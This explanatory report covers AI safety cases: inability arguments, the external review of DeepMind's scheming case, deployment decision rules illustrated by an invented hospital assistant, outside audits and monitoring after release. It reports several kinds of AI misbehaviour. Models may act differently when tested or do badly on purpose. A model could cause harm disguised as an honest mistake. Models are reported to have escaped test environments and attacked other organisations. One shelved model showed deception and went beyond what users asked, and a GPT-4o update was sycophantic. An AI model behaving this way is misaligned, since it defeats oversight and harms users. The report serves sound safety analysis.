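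Both findings can be true because OpenAI and AISI tested the model in different situations. A propensity argument is hard to make for the same reason, since a developer can test only some of the situations the model will encounter, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### The cyber inability template

In November 2024, researchers at GovAI and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published a detailed outline of an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wanted to make explicit the reasoning that developers already relied on when they tested models for dangerous abilities. The template has four stages:

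1. **Objective:** the developer claims that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides this into conventional attacks and new kinds of attack.
2. **Risk models:** for conventional attacks, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
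3. **Proxy tasks:** the developer chooses exercises that can stand in for a real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. It also sets a pass mark, based on how well people with different levels of skill perform.
4. **Evaluation:** the developer shows that the model, alone or with a person's help, stays below the pass mark.

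Each stage depends on further claims. A low score proves little if the exercises don't resemble real attacks, if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or if the model did badly on purpose. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model is bad at. The template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline to deal with new kinds of attack, which nobody can test in advance. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this response could be too slow to prevent damage, especially with models that anyone can download.

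At the time, the template suited models that failed realistic hacking tests. The strongest models no longer do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it, as described by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results were:

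| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

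The inability argument still fails. It requires the developer to show that a model lacks the ability even without safeguards, which is the condition AISI tested. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models at its Critical level. A developer of such a model now has to base its safety argument on safeguards or propensity.

Weaker models may still qualify for an inability argument, but not for long. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. The safeguards argument is also weak for open models because users can easily bypass their protections.

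### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances, such as who oversees it. Google DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

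*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside team's assessment of this argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its logic, looked for ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases against its main supports. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. Google DeepMind clarified the case's top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

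The reviewers praised the case for its clear argument and Google DeepMind for publishing its tests. But they found that the company had not defined important terms. It had not specified how much damage counts as "severe harm", or whether the "AI model" included tools and long-term memory. It limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

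They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. In each case, a single bad change passed through ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it.

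CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a person could cause such damage deliberately and go unnoticed. But they suggest that a scheming model might only need to make a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake, which takes much less skill than sustained deception.

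The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had listed several doubts about its own argument but had neither estimated the resulting risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one or meant it as research. If it was research, the undefined terms are less serious, but the weak link between the tests and real use is still a problem.

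### What AI safety cases have left out

The reviewers argued in one counter-case that a developer can't justify a high-risk deployment by testing the finished product alone. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, make this their main criticism of AI safety cases in general. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

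They find that AI safety cases have left out several established practices:

- **Evidence from the system's whole life.** Established safety cases begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. Most AI cases begin when the developer has a finished model to test. An earlier start would cover decisions such as which material about weapons to remove from the training data.
- **A risk assessment underneath the argument.** Engineers deal with the hazards first, then record the residual risk and name someone who is responsible for accepting it.
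- **A hazard log.** This is a running record of each hazard, what has to be done about it and who will do it. Feakins and colleagues think developers already have much of the material, spread across system cards, blog posts and test reports.
- **Arguments that connect evidence to claims.** In the cyber inability template, for instance, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack leads directly to evidence about monitoring, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough.

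They also object to writing separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Their own example, in GSN, covers a model's ability to help with weapons and its potential to deceive its developers. For each hazard, the example combines controls from development, deployment and the period after release.

The criticism is fair, but evidence about development may be less informative for AI than for aircraft. An aircraft engineer can usually predict what a thicker wing spar will do. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they often can't predict how a training decision will affect the model. Removing weapons material from the data is sensible, but the developer still has to test whether the finished model can help build a weapon. The example from Feakins and colleagues shows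 how to organise such evidence but does not estimate how much risk would remain.

### Criticisms of safety cases

Leveson criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they try to show that the system is unsafe.

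Supporters of safety cases have largely adopted this advice. Writers now record defeaters beside their claims, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case cited Leveson for their approach. The advice helps most when critics are independent and can see all the evidence. A developer that chooses both the tests and the objections can still leave out the most damaging ones, and outside reviewers may know only what the developer publishes.

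The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had treated it as a paper exercise. They assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

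Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He therefore blamed how people had done the work, and recommended shorter documents called "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. They say the way to prevent "paper safety" is to base the argument on risk management that engineers actually carry out.

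AI makes it easier to produce a safety case as a mere formality. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case written by AI may be coherent even if nobody in the organisation understands the system. They propose that decision-makers show their understanding by explaining the argument, reasoning with it, predicting what would happen in new circumstances, challenging it and revising it. The researchers designed tests of these abilities but had not yet tried them on anyone. They also note that developers don't give customers a safety case for the model itself, so the hospital would have to make its safety argument without one.

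Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. This reply is convincing when engineers start the case early, but weak when a company writes it in the last weeks before a release.

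There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, and this is the hardest criticism of them to answer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that such evidence is difficult to produce. Serious accidents are rare, and industries that use safety cases usually have strict regulators and technical standards too, so researchers can't easily separate the effects. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but practitioners may overrate a method they have used for years. There is more direct evidence, including the Google DeepMind review, that writing or reviewing an argument can expose gaps in it. Whether an organisation then closes those gaps depends on its managers and regulators.

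### Signs of a weak safety case

A reviewer can check for most of these signs without repeating any tests:

- **The top claim has no limit, conditions or end date.** Nobody could tell later whether "The model is safe for internal use" had turned out to be false.
- **The system tested differs from the system in use.** The reviewer can compare version numbers, tools, permissions and instructions.
- **Evidence sits directly under a broad claim.** For each result, the reviewer can ask what else would have to be true for the claim to follow, and whether the writer has defended it.
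- **Sources don't support the claims that cite them.** Reading a few of the most important ones is often enough to find out.
- **The arithmetic mixes best estimates with cautious bounds,** as the hospital's first total did.
- **Defeaters have no answer.** Each one should lead to a change, new evidence, or a residual risk that a named person has accepted.
- **Two supposedly separate arguments share a weakness,** such as the same graders, test questions or supplier.
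- **The case changed nothing.** If the team can't name a design change, a repeated test or a narrower claim that resulted from writing it, they probably wrote it after making up their minds.
- **Nobody can say what would prove it wrong.** The reviewer can ask the person who will sign the case which test result would have stopped the release.

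## Deciding whether to deploy, and who checks the decision

The invented hospital's safety case doesn't quite settle whether the system is safe enough to deploy. Its best estimate is about 1.9 serious injuries a year, against a limit of 2. But if the old service was as dangerous as it could have been, given its records, the total would be about 2.3. Someone still has to decide what to do, and a rule written in advance makes that decision harder to bias.

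### Five decisions and a rule for choosing

Under MANAGE 1.1, NIST asks organisations to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. It lists four responses to high-priority risks: mitigate, transfer, avoid and accept. Transferring a risk, for example through insurance, changes who pays for an injury but doesn't prevent it, so it shouldn't count towards meeting a limit on injuries.

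The organisation can deploy the system, restrict it to fewer users or tasks, add safeguards and reassess, delay deployment, or abandon the system. Abandoning it may mean keeping the old service, and NIST tells organisations to consider viable non-AI alternatives.

The choice depends on where the tolerance falls relative to the best estimate and the range around it. In this table, the lower bound is the lowest risk still compatible with the evidence at the required confidence:

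| Position of the estimate | Decision |
|---|---|
| Upper bound below the tolerance by at least the safety margin | Deploy |
| Upper bound below the tolerance, but by less than the margin | Restrict the first release and collect more evidence |
| Best estimate below the tolerance, upper bound above it | Delay for more tests, or add safeguards and reassess |
| Best estimate above the tolerance, lower bound below it | Add safeguards and reassess |
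| Lower bound above the tolerance | Redesign the system or abandon it |
| No usable estimate | Delay, or restrict the system to uses whose risk the organisation can estimate |

More tests narrow the range around the estimate but don't change the risk itself. Halving the gap between the true risk and the limit roughly quadruples the number of tests needed to tell them apart. Extra testing therefore suits a system whose estimate is well below the limit but comes from a small sample. With an estimate of 1.9 against a limit of 2, the hospital would do better to reduce the risk than to run more tests.

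Restricting a release may not reduce the risk as the organisation expects. The hospital's limit is a rate per 100,000 messages, so using the assistant for a tenth of the messages would reduce the number of injuries but not the rate, which falls only if the hospital excludes messages that are riskier than average. A small release is still useful when the evidence might be wrong, because it exposes fewer people to the mistake.

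A decision to delay should specify what evidence would end the delay. Otherwise, the delay can end just because the launch date has arrived. When OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, it said it would first use smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. It didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

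As an added safeguard, the hospital chooses to have a second pharmacist read the replies to the 40,000 messages a year that the assistant hands over. In a test, this check catches half of the dangerous errors, which lowers the cautious estimate of total injuries from 2.3 to about 1.8 a year. The check also takes nearly four hours a day, almost all the spare time the pharmacists had for clearing a backlog after an outage, so the hospital has to hire another pharmacist.

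The remaining margin of 0.2 is small. The experts guessed that 1 missed draft in 10 injures a patient. If the rate is instead 1 in 5, the hospital should expect about 2.7 injuries a year from a full release. It therefore limits the first release to a tenth of its messages, which would reduce the expected injuries at that rate to about 0.27 a year.

### Who should sign

The team that built the system should confirm that the system's description and test results are accurate, because nobody else knows them as well. But the team shouldn't decide alone whether to deploy. Its members have spent months on the system and may be judged on whether it ships, and they probably share any assumption that caused a gap in the tests.

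Senior managers can have the same bias. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives, who could have acted on the warning but were also responsible for the schedule, told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

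The person who decides should therefore have the authority to refuse deployment and as little responsibility as possible for the launch date. At the hospital, the medical director decides. The chief pharmacist confirms that there are enough staff, and a pharmacist from another hospital reviews the safety case and writes down any objections. The vendor supplies evidence but has no vote. The patient panel that agreed to the limit sees the decision before the release.

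The decision record should contain the estimate, its range, the tolerance, the reasons for the decision and the date the approval expires. NIST also asks organisations to document which residual risks they have accepted, transferred or barely reduced, and to set up procedures for disclosing them to organisations that buy or use the system. The hospital's medical director signs to accept one specific risk, that of relying on five experts' guess at how likely a missed draft is to injure someone.

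### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes a more formal procedure for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI believes that developers of the most capable models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

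In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes the steps for approving a training run. The training team writes an argument that covers how it trains the model to behave as intended and how it contains and monitors the model. Another team member then looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors receive enough access to verify it.

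OpenAI also wants a run to pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time. It plans to pause all affected runs when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to grade other models, so that they can remove its effects. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it announced them.

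Reviewers are more likely to stop a dangerous run if each of them has a veto. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. With vetoes, they stop 94% of runs with such a flaw, compared with 65% under a majority vote. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound runs, together they block 27% of them. Vetoes also help less if all three reviewers rely on the same faulty test.

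These guidelines concern training runs, and only some of them apply to deployment. The written dissent is easy to adapt. For example, the hospital could pay an outside pharmacist for a week to argue that its assistant is unsafe. Vetoes can be used too, but at OpenAI they are held by senior employees, whose company earns money from a release while much of the risk falls on other people. Deployment decisions therefore need someone from outside the company more than training decisions do.

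Automatic pauses can be used in deployment only where a fallback is ready to take over the service. A safety case for training can't replace one for deployment, because training changes the model, and after release the developer has to deal with misuse and with requests its staff never thought of.

A written dissent is useful only if its author feels free to be honest. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny mishandling sensitive information. They write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the dismissals have left former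 colleagues afraid to speak.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, saying that the three fired safety team members had committed a "significant breach of trust" and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Either way, employees who review a safety case need a written rule on what they may share with outside experts, or cautious ones will share nothing.

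### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it issued the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

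The decision shows that safety results can stop a release at OpenAI, even one that is only weeks away. The company gave up some revenue and publicly admitted that a product had failed. But its explanation describes only the kinds of behaviour that worried it, and leaves out the test scores, the level of deception OpenAI would have accepted, and how far the model was from that level. Its wording is also inconsistent, since "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss and "high levels of deception" suggests a wide one.

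Without the earlier scores and pass mark, outsiders also can't check whether later releases, such as GPT-6.2 Astra in November, met the same standard. OpenAI could allow that check by publishing the pass mark and both models' results on the same tests. If it fears that publishing the tests would help developers train models to pass them, it could show the tests to an auditor and publish the auditor's conclusion.

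A company that withholds a model from the public could still let its staff use it internally. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe in both settings, so internal use needs its own recorded decision.

### Outside checks

Before putting a high-risk AI system on the EU market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment itself for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products, unless the provider has fully applied the harmonised standards. For AI in medical devices, the conformity assessment is part of the device's own assessment, which usually involves a notified body. A vendor selling an assistant like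 the hospital's in the EU would therefore probably need a certificate from a notified body, which could refuse to issue one.

These assessments begin when the Act's other high-risk rules take effect, in December 2027 or August 2028. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment. General-purpose models don't go through these assessments, and the European Commission supervises their providers under separate rules.

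Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that leading developers in the United States (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December to carry out the White House accord they signed in September. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards are finished. The accord is voluntary, and a company would not break the law by ignoring an auditor's objection.

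Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit can show whether a company follows its procedures, but it is too infrequent to check each release. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework can easily pass.

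OpenAI already lets some outsiders look more closely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a dispute process and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Assessors inside the company can find problems that never appear in a published report, but OpenAI chose them and can stop inviting them.

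The UK's AISI is a strong testing body with little formal power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so there is no guarantee that it sees new models before release or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's.

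The committee lists ten things missing from the UK's framework, including definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, evidence of safety before release, independent verification of safety claims, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. It concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. This answers a question that company frameworks leave open, but it is a recommendation, and the committee acknowledges that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside UK jurisdiction.

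An outside check can stop an unsafe release only if the checker has enough access to find the problem, a stated level of acceptable risk to judge it against, and the power to refuse. A notified body can refuse, but the draft EU standard sets no acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's assessors have access but no public risk tolerance to apply. None of these arrangements yet provides all three for the most capable models.

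### Making each advance depend on a safety case

Some people want to use safety cases to control the pace of AI development as a whole. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Alek Westover, 2026) describes a popular version of this idea. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would halt development until it had addressed their concerns.

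This approach is attractive because it makes progress depend on evidence. A company with good safeguards can continue, and one without them has a strong reason to develop some, whereas a fixed pause would hold back both. Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future rules. OpenAI has since proposed a series of capability thresholds, at each of which developers would show that they have adequate safeguards before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how to pass it.

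Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks this is the wrong approach for now. One objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements. A supporter could reply that strict auditors would then reject every case and development would stop, which is the rule's purpose. The objection therefore depends on auditors accepting arguments they should reject.

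An experiment could test whether they do. Researchers could train dangerous behaviour into some models, give auditors safety cases for a mixture of these and other models, and count how many of the dangerous ones the auditors approve. If the auditors approved none of 20 dangerous models, the true approval rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that bound below 1% would take about 300 dangerous models, with none approved. Even then, the planted dangers might be easier to find than those that arise by themselves, but a bad result would be strong evidence for Westover's view.

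Westover also expects heavy pressure to continue AI progress, which would turn safety cases into a stamp of approval for companies that carry on dangerously. The warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored are evidence of such pressure, though the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it doesn't always determine the outcome. A public record of every safety case would provide better evidence, including cases that auditors rejected and cases where management overruled the auditors. Researchers could also test Westover's worry that regulators or auditors might favour some companies, by removing the company's name and launch date from a case and seeing whether a second group of auditors reaches the same verdict.

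The remaining objection is that deployment isn't the only danger. Westover imagines a magic box that shows whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, and argues that a company using it could still go wrong. Thieves could steal the model, or the methods behind it, before any release. A company that plans to stop just short of danger might also fail to stop in time, like a driver approaching a cliff with weaker brakes than expected. Other companies and countries may not believe a promise to pause later, whereas making sacrifices to pause now shows that the company is serious.

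The Hugging Face breach settles part of this, because it happened during internal testing. OpenAI's guidelines address that problem by requiring a safety argument before a training run continues, but a safety argument about one run doesn't prevent the theft of research ideas. Companies could gauge how serious the danger of theft is by letting independent security teams try to steal a model and publish how long it took. Estimates of how many months a stolen method would save a rival would also help.

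Westover would prefer temporary rules that require less judgement while a science of risk assessment develops. Such rules could ban using any model for AI research until it is six months old, or cap the computing power that companies spend on that research. An inspector could check them more easily than a safety case. But following them doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe to release, and Westover agrees that risk assessment should inform the pace of AI development. The objections are a strong reason not to rely on safety cases alone to restrain the most capable models, but they give a hospital or a carmaker much less reason to stop using safety cases, because the risks of their systems are easier to bound.

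### How decisions go wrong

An organisation can loosen its tolerance after seeing the results without changing the headline figure. Suppose someone at the hospital suggests using 80% confidence because 95% seems excessive. The bound on dangerous drafts would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900 with no new tests. To prevent this, the person who signs can get the dated tolerance from someone outside the team and compare it word for word with the one in the safety case.

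Unrecorded exceptions weaken even a properly made decision. For example, a clinic might ask to use the assistant for teenagers over a holiday weekend, and a manager might agree by telephone. If exceptions like this grew to 2% of messages and produced dangerous drafts ten times as often as the rest, total dangerous drafts would rise by 18%. The safety case would not show this because it would still describe only adults. An exception may be reasonable, but it needs a written reason, a named approver and an end date.

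People also mistake a lack of reported problems for evidence of safety. A test may find no failures in a group of patients because it included few of them, and a lack of alarms proves nothing if nobody was watching, as OpenAI found when its models broke into Hugging Face. A lack of objections from staff doesn't show that the system is safe either, so before signing, the medical director can ask each reviewer for their strongest reason to refuse, and should be wary if none has one.

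## Keeping the demonstration valid after release

The invented hospital's medical director has approved the assistant for a tenth of its messages. The approval relies on tests of one version of the assistant, with one team of pharmacists and the patients who happened to write during three months. After release, patients will start taking new medicines, pharmacists will come to trust the drafts, the supplier will replace the model, and someone may discover a wording that gets the assistant to agree to a higher dose. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on responding to risks, calls the resulting changes in performance "drift" and warns that they can make harm more likely.

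### Events that should reopen the safety case

An expiry date is necessary but not enough, because a change in January could leave a false claim in place until a review in December. The hospital therefore lists in advance the events that reopen its safety case, and links each one to the claim it puts in doubt:

| Event | Claim in doubt | What the hospital rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions, tools or permissions | Dangerous drafts are rare, and the hand-over rule removes most of them | The full test, on fresh messages |
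| New edition of the medicines reference | Drafts about the affected medicines are safe | Drafts about those medicines |
| New patient group, drug recall or unusual season | The test messages resemble real ones | The mix of messages, then a graded sample |
| New staff, heavier workload or a different screen | Pharmacists catch nearly all dangerous drafts | Planted errors |
| New method of attack | Deliberate misuse seldom succeeds | A fresh attempt by skilled testers |
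| Injury or near-miss, here or at another user of the same model | Whichever claim the investigation shows to be wrong | That claim and any that depend on it |
| Expansion from a tenth of messages to all of them | Pharmacists can cope with an outage | Timed drills at the new volume |
| Monitoring alarm or expiry date | Depends on the alarm; at expiry, all of them | The affected claims, or the whole case |

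Some of these events happen outside the organisation. According to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*, a New York regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can require them to update their risk assessments. Such models give attackers better tools, even if a bank's own software has not changed.

NIST recommends keeping one database of errors and near-misses and another of system changes, including the reason for each change and how staff tested it. Comparing the dates in the two can show, for example, that complaints about one medicine began the day after an update.

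### Why counting injuries is too slow

The hospital's tolerance is a limit on injuries, but counting injuries is a slow and unreliable way to monitor it. Suppose the assistant handles all 200,000 messages and the true rate is 2 injuries a year. An alarm set at 5 or more injuries a year would go off by chance in about 5% of years. If the true rate doubled to 4, the alarm would still go off in only 37% of years, so the hospital would miss most doublings and wait up to a year to detect the others.

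Lowering the alarm threshold to 4 injuries would catch 57% of doublings but cause more false alarms. The first release gives even less information because it handles only a tenth of the messages. Even if injuries doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, two years in three would have none.

The hospital therefore needs signals that appear more often than injuries and earlier in the chain:

- **Dangerous drafts caught by pharmacists** are the closest to the harm. A rise suggests that the assistant is getting worse or that the messages are getting harder.
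- **The hand-over rate** should be about 20%, and a jump suggests that the messages or the model have changed.
- **Overrides** are drafts that pharmacists rewrite or reject. NIST recommends keeping statistics on these. They are common enough to show a change within days, but many concern tone or spelling, so the hospital counts changes to medicines, doses and warnings separately.

### Setting an alarm limit

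NIST names many things to track but gives no method for deciding when a number is too high. The hospital can use its invented figures to work out a limit on how many dangerous drafts pharmacists catch. At full volume, its safety case allows for up to 80 dangerous drafts a year among the messages the assistant keeps. Pharmacists should catch 95% of them, which is 76 a year or about 6.3 a month.

If the drafts are independent, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events is

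*P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!*

Adding up these chances shows how each possible limit would perform:

| Alarm when the monthly count reaches | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of an alarm in a month if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.8% | 72% |
| 12 | 2.9% | 61% |
| 13 | 1.3% | 50% |

The hospital chooses 13, which gives a false alarm about once in six years. A doubling has an 88% chance of setting off the alarm within three months.

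Smaller rises are a problem because the hospital has little margin. Its cautious estimate is 1.8 injuries a year against a limit of 2, and dangerous drafts account for about half of the estimated injuries. A lasting rise of just over a fifth in dangerous drafts would use up the margin but would trigger the alarm in only about one month in twenty. Staff should therefore also look for runs of high counts. Monthly counts of 11, 12 and 12 would not trigger the alarm, but at the expected rate the chance of three months in a row with 11 or more is about 1 in 5,000. Every quarter, the hospital puts its latest figures into the full risk calculation and compares the result with its tolerance.

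The limit is also based on the highest rate the safety case allows. If pharmacists usually catch only 2 dangerous drafts a month, the count could triple without an alarm. After a few months, the hospital can add a lower limit based on its usual monthly count. Exceeding this limit would lead to an investigation but wouldn't stop the service.

A more serious weakness is that the count also falls when pharmacists pay less attention. If they start catching 80% of dangerous drafts instead of 95%, the count drops from 76 to 64 a year, while the number they miss rises from 4 to 16. To detect this, the hospital keeps planting errors, 20 a month, and raises an alarm if pharmacists miss 4 or more of that month's errors. If pharmacists still catch 95%, this gives a false alarm in 1.6% of months. If they catch only 80%, it raises the alarm in 59% of months.

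During the first release, pharmacists should catch fewer than one real dangerous draft a month, so the hospital relies more on the planted errors and the hand-over rate. The assistant should hand over about 333 of roughly 1,670 messages a month, or 20%. If the rate varied only by chance, it would nearly always stay between 17% and 23%. Holidays and flu make real months vary more, so the hospital widens the range once it has seen some ordinary months.

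Each additional alarm signal adds false alarms. With ten independent signals, each with a 1.3% chance of a false alarm in a given month, about one month in eight would bring at least one. Staff who see too many false alarms will stop taking alarms seriously, so a few signals, each with a written response and a person responsible for it, are better than many.

### Measuring the response

Once something has gone wrong, the harm depends on how long it continues. It helps to measure four periods separately:

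- **Time to detect** runs from the first faulty output until a person or program notices the problem.
- **Time to decide** runs from then until someone with authority orders a response.
- **Time to stop** runs until faulty outputs no longer reach anyone.
- **Time to restore** runs until normal service resumes on a version with evidence that it is safe.

The number of affected drafts is then

*drafts per hour × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)*

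The invented assistant writes about 18 drafts an hour at full volume. If staff notice an outdated reference after 6 hours, wait 12 hours for the medical director to decide, and then stop the assistant within a minute, about 330 drafts are affected. If the pharmacist on duty can stop the assistant without asking, and takes 10 minutes, the number falls to about 113. Giving a junior employee that authority costs almost nothing, whereas faster detection usually requires more software or more staff.

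The time to restore the system isn't in the formula, but it determines how long pharmacists have to work without it. Restoring is usually fastest when the hospital can return to an earlier version that has already passed its tests, though the hospital should check that this version wasn't replaced because it was unsafe. NIST recommends setting criteria for redeployment and preserving material for later investigation, so staff should save the faulty version and its records before changing anything.

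### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough detail to reconstruct the response:

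| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | It is clear that the model's behaviour falls short; late that night, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Detection took up to three days and the complete withdrawal about five. Changing the instructions was a useful intermediate step because OpenAI could do it quickly, while it withdrew the update fully at a slower pace to keep the service stable. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not estimate how many of them the update harmed.

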